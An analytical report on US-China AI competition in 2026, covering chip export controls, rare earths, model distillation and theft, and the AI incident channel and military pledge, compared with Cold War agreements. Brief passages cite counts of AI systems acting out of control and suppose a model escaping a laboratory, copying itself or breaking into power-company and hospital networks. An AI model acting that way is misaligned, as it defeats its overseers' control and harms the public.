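Far fewer chips reached mainland China, largely because of Beijing. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first batches under Chinese import licences. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. By then, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong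 as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia has not recorded most of those chips as licensed sales, or the count is too high.

On November 16, BIS announced a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing any. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, whereas developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. BIS counts linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting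 the work among them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule's timing seems to have more to do with Washington than with anything new in Beijing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. News reports call her an alleged Chinese spy. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's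 writers. The Korea Times adds that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before he meets Xi, so the rule may have been intended partly for bargaining.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China also promised to take any necessary countermeasures.

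### Whether Washington wants protection or harm

The official reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips, and to make those "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule exempts computing for online retailers and social media companies, which fits a military aim better than an attempt to damage China's whole economy.

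Other evidence points to a wider aim. The licence requirement covers the whole of China, so a Chinese hospital needs permission just as a missile laboratory does. In 2023 BIS also restricted Nvidia's best gaming card, whose TPP was slightly over the limit. In September 2022, weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave up the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in chips and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Keeping the largest possible lead requires holding the other side back, whatever it plans to do with the chips. Morrison Foerster also describes the long-term purpose as limiting Chinese companies' computing power for both military and civilian AI.

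Washington also accepted a commercial loss, since the controls put at risk Nvidia's revenue from China, about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

Under Trump, the United States has also sought to gain from chip sales to China. Its charges of 15% and then 25% on those sales make little sense as security policy, because taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less dangerous. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the point of selling was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The United States could later use that dependence to coerce China, and Chinese officials understood his remark that way.

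The United States has sometimes restricted allies too, but much more narrowly. In the 1960s it blocked sales of powerful computers to the French nuclear weapons programme, but did not try to keep them from French industry in general. In the 1980s it fought Japan over chip sales without trying to stop Japan from making advanced chips. The controls on China go well beyond both cases. They are the strongest evidence of adversarial rivalry on the American side, though the H200 licences weaken that evidence.

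### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. Most are not especially rare, but separating them is dirty and difficult, and China does about 90% of the world's refining. This gives China leverage over the rest of the world comparable to America's in chip design.

China used this hold in stages, and each stage followed an American move closely:

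- On December 3, 2024, the day after the American rules on memory chips, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These are not rare earths, but chipmakers and arms manufacturers need them.
- On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.
- On October 9, 2025, ten days after the United States had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods containing Chinese material.

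The October 2025 rules were the most ambitious. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing would have decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. The rules copied America's foreign direct product rule and would have given China a say in who makes AI chips anywhere. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, both governments suspended their latest controls for a year, but China kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April 2025. The trade truce now runs to January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

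This sequence fits the spiral model better than the two countries' AI plans do, because each Chinese step came within ten days of an American one. But a ministry doesn't write a worldwide licensing system in ten days, so Beijing must have prepared the measures beforehand, and the timing would look the same if it had been waiting for an excuse. The suspension is better evidence of Beijing's motives. A government that wanted above all to cripple American AI would not have suspended its strongest measure in return for relief from tariffs and listings, so the October rules look mainly like leverage.

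Most of these licences formally apply to every country, but that did not help the companies that needed the parts. In the spring of 2025, Ford stopped a plant in Chicago and Suzuki stopped a production line in Japan because they lacked rare-earth parts. Carmakers in third countries were harmed by a dispute they had no part in, much as Malaysian data centres are now.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

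On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, government or key infrastructure.

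Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and anything already public in a paper or an open-source release would be exempt. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI as one reason for the draft, naming systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately, before any rules were final.

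China's draft export controls would do very little to hold the United States back. American companies lead in AI models and do not depend on Chinese ones, and a country gains nothing by denying its rival technology that the rival already has. The draft makes more sense as protection for China's own secrets, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and aimed at no particular country. Most governments guard their military AI even from friendly governments.

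AsiaOne reports that in July Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. This measure would be more revealing, because China would be giving up foreign users to keep its best models at home, as a country expecting a decisive race might.

### Copying, theft and travel

The main American complaint about Chinese conduct is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely train new models on the outputs of their own older ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models.

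Anthropic published the most detailed evidence. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It described how it had traced the accounts but did not release the logs, so outsiders can't check the count.

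As a rough estimate, 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Distilled answers are disproportionately valuable because developers use such examples late in training to teach reasoning and tool use. Still, nobody built an entire model from them.

The US government accused Chinese companies in April 2026, ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, and again in September, when it named six. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) quotes officials saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy called the allegations "baseless". In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek had denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but conceded that the web pages it had collected contained some text from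 OpenAI's models. That could explain why Chinese chatbots have occasionally introduced themselves as ChatGPT, but not the use of thousands of fake accounts.

The copying very probably happened, since several American companies complained of it separately and the companies they accused had strong reasons to do it. AsiaOne's report gives no basis for the word "likely", on which any conclusion about the Chinese state depends. Even a government that knew might have regarded distillation as a breach of contract between companies. The motive is plainly gain. Copying a model does not make the original worse, though it makes the investment behind it less profitable.

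Theft is more serious. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems while setting up a business in China. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict therefore establishes what Ding intended or knew, but it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing asked him to do it.

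Espionage is also common between friendly states. The United States tapped German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, so a spying case is much weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds. Sabotage would be strong evidence, but the ledger contains no case of one government damaging the other's AI systems, and no threat of force over AI.

Both governments also restrict people's movement. China has told some AI leaders to stay away from the United States and has reportedly tolerated or encouraged tighter measures by companies. In March 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. That May, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By August, Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. No US ally has faced such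 a threat against its students, but the reversal suggests that the administration had no settled aim.

### What still flows

Against all this stands a large amount of ordinary contact.

Chinese models are widely used abroad. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that they accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American models are used much less in China. OpenAI has blocked access from China since July 2024, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

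American and Chinese researchers still work together. *Wired* examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in machine learning, and found that 141 had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share was about 3% in both years, which is small for the two countries that do the most AI research, but there was no sign of a collapse.

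American universities enrolled 265,919 students from China in the 2024–25 academic year, 29% fewer than at the peak of 372,532 five years earlier. That is still far more than the few dozen graduate students a year that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged under their 1958 agreement.

Investment has suffered most. Between 2015 and 2021, American investors took part in 401 funding deals for Chinese AI companies, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The deals raised $40.2 billion, including money from other countries. Since January 2025, American rules have barred investment in Chinese developers of the most powerful models and in makers of advanced chips. The rules apply only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

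These ties show that neither government treats every contact as a danger. They are weaker evidence of goodwill, because companies, universities and families maintain them, and government intervention has mostly reduced them. The H200 licences are the main exception.

### Holding China back or pushing it forward

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese companies lack computing power more than anything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The requests to ship 3.4 million chips also suggest this, even allowing for applicants who asked for more than they expected to get. AsiaOne, reporting on China's draft controls, credits the American restrictions with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. If McGuire is right, the shortage won't end soon. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei, China's leading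 AI chipmaker, would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and 2% in 2027.

Opponents reply that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. Before the controls, almost all Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia's chips. In 2025, domestic suppliers took about 41% of China's market for AI accelerators, according to the research firm IDC. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) thought that Nvidia had returned too late, because Chinese chips already dominated the market by August 2026. Huang argued throughout that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), though he was defending his own company's sales.

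Smuggling also weakens the case for the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to tell how much of China's progress depended on smuggled chips.

The events of 2026 do not fit Huang's argument well. If a lack of Nvidia chips was driving China towards self-reliance, offering the chips should have slowed that shift. Washington approved nearly 900,000, but Beijing refused to let most of them in, although Chinese companies wanted them. China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls, and in late 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The American restrictions probably strengthened that policy and convinced private companies that it was necessary. But relaxing them has not reversed it,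 and a careful buyer would not depend on American chips after Washington changed its rules four times in two years.

Much of the disagreement also comes from treating two kinds of control as one. A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many substitutes China can make. McGuire's estimates suggest that the tool controls hold China back more, since Chinese chipmakers have plenty of buyers but still can't meet demand. Selling chips while withholding tools, which is roughly what Washington did for most of 2026, might have slowed Chinese self-reliance if Beijing had cooperated.

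Beijing's refusal also has a disadvantage for China. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong really exist, they would give Chinese developers several times the computing power of anything they have announced, at a time when their models may be slipping further behind. Letting the chips through would suggest that Beijing values catching up more than independence, while leaving them in the warehouse would mean accepting a slower start in AI to avoid depending on a country that might cut off the supply.

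## Judging how far the competition is managed

Even hostile states can keep rules with each other. Since 2023 the United States and China have held several rounds of talks on AI and announced a handful of agreements. An agreement of this kind needs five things before it manages much:

- a channel, meaning named people on each side who can reach each other quickly
- limits, meaning acts that both governments have agreed to avoid
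- a trigger, so that both know which events call for a warning or bring a limit into force
- a check, so that each can find out whether the other is complying
- survival, meaning that it still works after the two have quarrelled about something else

Some useful arrangements have only one or two of these. A phone line between governments, for example, is useful even without agreed limits. But a government that would gain from breaking a rule will probably break it eventually if nobody can tell.

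### The talks under Biden

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States and 26 other countries, along with the European Union, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on a plan to test new models before release.

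Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese side included the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, though both sides described the talks as constructive.

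Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, and the two governments agreed to hold a second dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports. That dialogue had not taken place when Biden left office.

The one limit from these years concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use them. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The promise required little of either country, since Washington had already adopted the same position in its 2022 nuclear policy and neither leader had any obvious wish to hand the decision to a machine. Neither country can inspect the other's command system. The statement is valuable mainly because a future government that wanted to automate a launch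 decision would have to break a public commitment made by its country's leader.

After Lima, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### Beijing accepts the word "competition"

When Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement four days later on the government website gov.cn. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit.

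They also adopted "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship as a whole. Beijing's explanation of the phrase includes competition "within proper limits". This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because for years Chinese officials had refused to call the relationship competitive at all. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that what Washington called competition was really containment and suppression. At Woodside, Xi told Biden that competition between major countries could not solve the world's problems. Accepting the label would have made it harder for China to object to American restrictions, since competitors can be expected to withhold things from each other. Chinese officials were also wary of the "guardrails" that Biden's team offered, which some Chinese officials and scholars compared to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed.

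By May 2026 Beijing had stopped disputing that the two countries compete and had begun to argue about how far the competition may go. A government has to accept that it is competing before it can negotiate limits. China's use of rare earths as leverage in 2025 probably helped bring about this change, because it showed that China could hurt the United States too, so limits would protect both countries rather than only the weaker one.

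The two governments have not agreed on which limits are proper. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that they define "strategic stability" differently. American nuclear planners use the term for a situation in which neither side could gain by striking first. Chinese officials apply it to the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. A new chip restriction could therefore be a breach under the Chinese definition but would be irrelevant under the planners' definition.

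The American wording has moved slightly towards China's. In May, the White House wrote in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it had added "respect", a word Chinese diplomats have long asked for. The addition matters to diplomats, but it doesn't clearly forbid any specific act.

The two governments set up a more solid arrangement for ordinary trade, a Board of Trade to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. It first met on November 13. But it covers only "non-sensitive goods". CFR points out that this excludes advanced chips, AI, military technology and export controls, so the best-organised part of the relationship has the least to do with AI leadership.

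### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The AI talks began in New York on September 20. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had reported that Bessent would lead them for the United States and that they would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, but they were part of a larger meeting. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng spent eight hours with Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry afterwards called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI and placed them within their regular trade consultations.

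One advantage of discussing AI in the trade talks is that both governments want those talks to continue, so they have a reason to keep attending. Twelve days before the New York meeting, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but the Chinese delegation still came. The disadvantage is that trade negotiators don't run AI tests or command navies.

After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and they are almost the same. The governments established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, set the next exchange for November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The American version, from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit, uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, and Yonhap's *Trump,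 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it. The Chinese version uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The difference in names is harmless in itself, but the Chinese government was still using the old name a day after the White House announced that the leaders had agreed on the new one. When only one government describes an agreement, there is some reason to doubt it, even on a minor subject.

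Neither version has any detail on how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu added that China had not named anyone to take the calls, and that the two sides disagreed over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. Huxiu's article is commentary, so the details may be wrong, but neither government has published anything that addresses them.

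Somebody in Beijing understood the gaps well. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, people close to the Chinese negotiators explain that time had been short and that the details would have to wait until November. The account then lists what was missing:

- a shared definition of a major risk and of a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
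- what happens to a government that fails to report

### Trump's objections

Trump seemed less interested in all this than his officials were. Early on September 24, hours before he received Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Guo Jiakun seemed to see China's position differently. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on September 28 he called the AI dialogue integral to the new relationship.

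The next day Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by October 2 he had announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American technology companies but still refused to work with China on AI safety.

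Trump's remarks are consistent with the September agreement if he is willing to manage accidents but not the race itself. A line for warning China about an accident doesn't slow any American company down, whereas joint rules on developing AI might. His remarks still did some damage, because officials find it harder to get people and money for a project that their president dismisses within a week of announcing it.

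### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent described the administration's hopes in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. His description is close to Rudd's managed strategic competition, with rules but little friendship.

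The following week, on November 16, Washington announced new chip curbs. The same day, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and she replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Despite these tensions, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

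There are three accounts of what they agreed about AI, and they don't match.

Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he promised not to allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent went further in a television interview the next day. He described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from him. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI may not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, nobody launches a "major military operation"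 without a human involved.

These rules would forbid quite different things. Suppose a general orders an attack, and during it a drone chooses and strikes a target without human approval. The strike breaks the rule about any military decision. It satisfies the rule about launching an operation, because a human launched the attack. Whether it breaks the rule about major actions depends on the meaning of "major".

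The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. It reports Xi arguing that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's proposal about AI in general. The only agreement the account reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for constructive strategic stability.

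The military pledge rests on an American official's word. He may well be right about what Trump and Xi said, and China has its own reasons to fear an American machine starting a fight. But a promise that one side has never acknowledged in public would be easy to deny. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Even an honest government could satisfy it with very little human review. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each. The Pentagon has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the pledge may not change American practice.

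There is no clear public sign that the second round of the AI dialogue took place. ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent said officials would discuss AI risks and the incident line in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention such a session. On November 24, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as due in November. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is roughly what Bessent had expected them to discuss already. The officials may have met without announcing the meeting or its results.

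### The hotline of 1963

Newspapers have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That hotline was actually a pair of teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent over a wire. Its designers chose text because a hurried conversation through interpreters could make a crisis worse.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline because Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On June 20, 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum that fixed the cable route, the backup radio link, the equipment and the encryption. The line opened on August 30. Operators at the Pentagon and in Moscow staffed it day and night and tested it every hour. The Americans sent passages from literature so that the tests could not be mistaken for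 a political message.

The line between Washington and Moscow was working 71 days after the two governments signed the 1963 memorandum. By December 5, 2026, 71 days had also passed since the White House announced the AI incident channel with Beijing, and neither government had reported that it was working. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 memorandum came at the end of the technical negotiations and the 2026 announcement came before them. The difference still matters, because Washington and Beijing have only agreed to have a channel, which is where Washington and Moscow stood some months before they signed.

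The hotline had no limits and no trigger, so the leaders used it when they thought they should. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying towards the fighting. An AI channel should serve almost exactly this purpose, explaining a frightening event before the other side guesses at its meaning.

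But Moscow could see American aircraft on radar. When a model copies itself out of a laboratory or breaks into a power company's network, the other government may see nothing, or may see an attack without knowing where it came from. Leaders can manage without an agreed trigger for contact if both know there is a crisis, but here only one of them may know, which makes a trigger more necessary. The nearest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That agreement set a loose threshold for contact, and the AI channel has no equivalent.

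The United States and China have several direct lines of communication, but their record is poor. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled military talks, including a regular meeting on safety at sea, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to treat contact as a favour that it withdraws when it is angry, which is when Washington considers contact most useful.

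Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before they need the AI line in a crisis. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start. If a government answered them every day in quiet times, stopping would be a visible decision. The September talks also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, and this may matter as much as the AI line.

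### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other and sometimes collided. In 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In May 1972 the two navies agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations. Ships could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They had to use agreed signals and give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met each year to review them.

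Serious incidents became much less common, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The navies kept the agreement going through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the bitter years that followed.

The agreement worked partly because captains could check compliance themselves, for example by seeing where a gun was pointing. Both navies also had something to lose from a collision, and the agreement did not require either to build fewer ships. The naval arms race continued. An AI agreement could likewise reduce accidents without slowing anyone's development, which is perhaps the most that Trump would accept. It would be far harder to check, because an American official can't see whether a Chinese laboratory has tested a model, or whether a Chinese officer read the screen before pressing the button.

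The table applies the five requirements to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Channel | Limits | Trigger | Check | Survived a quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Little to test |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | One meeting | No | No | No | No second round |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | No | Yes, one | Clear | No | No known breach |
| Constructive strategic stability, May 2026 | Leaders' meetings | Undefined | No | No | So far |
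| AI dialogue, September 2026 | One known session | No | No | No | Once, in September |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Promised | No | Undefined | No | Untested |
| Military pledge, November 2026 | No | By the American account | Vague | No | Untested |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | No | Leaders' judgement | Hourly tests of the line | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Clear | Captains' own eyes | Yes |

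None of the AI arrangements has a check, and only the nuclear statement has both a limit and a clear trigger. The series of summits has survived best. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, observed in September that tensions since May had not caused a rupture, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead after another round of chip curbs. That is progress compared with 2022, when one visit to Taiwan stopped several sets of talks. So the two leaders are managing their relationship, but so far they have put hardly any rules on AI. Taiwan is still the most likely cause of a break. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions.

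### Which incidents would count

The alert threshold determines whether the channel is useful. Huxiu cites a British research group, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. If each government reported every such case, nobody would read the messages, but most warnings would come too late if governments reported only catastrophes.

Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning reveals what a country's models can do and how its safeguards failed. Suppose that sending one costs a government C in embarrassment and lost secrets, that silence carries a probability p of the other side mistaking the incident for an attack, and that such a mistake would cost D. If a warning removes the danger of a mistake, the government gains by sending it when

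pD > C.

In an invented example, D is 100 and C is 5. An American model escapes from a test and damages a Chinese hospital's computers. If there is a 20% chance that Beijing takes this for an attack, pD is 20, which exceeds C, and Washington should call. If the company instead stops the model before it reaches China, the chance of a mistake falls to 1%. pD is then 1, less than C, and Washington says nothing, although both countries might have learned a great deal from the near miss. A purely voluntary channel will therefore mainly carry reports of incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway. To hear about the rest, the two governments would need a duty to report and a penalty for ignoring it, which is the last item on Yuyuan Tantian's list.

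An incident from spring 2026 shows how awkward this could be. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN report, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment. The case became public two days before the New York talks, but neither government has connected it to the incident channel.

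The channel might not have helped. Washington is unlikely to have phoned Beijing to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. A call before the boarding might have cleared up the error, but only if the officers planning the raid had been willing to warn China about it. Human review prevented the clash, which supports the principle Bessent described in November and suggests that the reviewer needs enough time and authority to say no. The event was also both an AI incident and a military crisis, so if different ministries ran separate lines for the two, each could easily wait for the other to call.

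### Is Beijing buying time?

Some American sceptics think China wants the talks mainly to gain time. Its companies are behind in models and further behind in chips. A calm relationship discourages new American restrictions while China builds its industry, and a standing dialogue gives officials in Washington a reason to put off anything that might disrupt it. China's refusal to admit most of the H200 chips fits this reading. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" with its chips. The Heritage Foundation therefore recommends that Washington use the summits to make China keep its earlier promises, and avoid strategic concessions.

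The sceptics are probably right that Beijing wants time, but it is less clear that the talks have gained it much. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Shenzhen, while the dialogue was under way. The United States is also using the calm, because it needs years to develop other sources of rare earths. A government that wants a quiet decade has good reason to keep the rules for that long. The danger comes later, if China catches up and no longer needs the calm, so the sceptics' argument is best taken as a reason to include checks in an agreement from the start.

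A skeptic might also suspect that Beijing is shifting the burden of restraint onto the United States. China gives up little by calling for AI that stays under human control while American companies are building the most powerful models, and the United States, as the leader, would lose the most from any joint slowdown. A duty to report incidents would also fall mainly on American companies, at least at first, because stronger models cause more serious incidents and American companies publish more about theirs. Beijing could use the phrase "within proper limits" against export controls, but the phrase does not obviously apply to subsidies or copied models.

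That would be a serious objection to a treaty on the pace of development. It is much weaker against what the two governments have agreed, which slows neither country and applies equally to both. Reporting would also bind Chinese companies, whose models worry Washington. In the interview about the military pledge, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials can make a similar complaint about Washington, which wants China's help in preventing accidents while it tries to keep China behind. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) states in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem.

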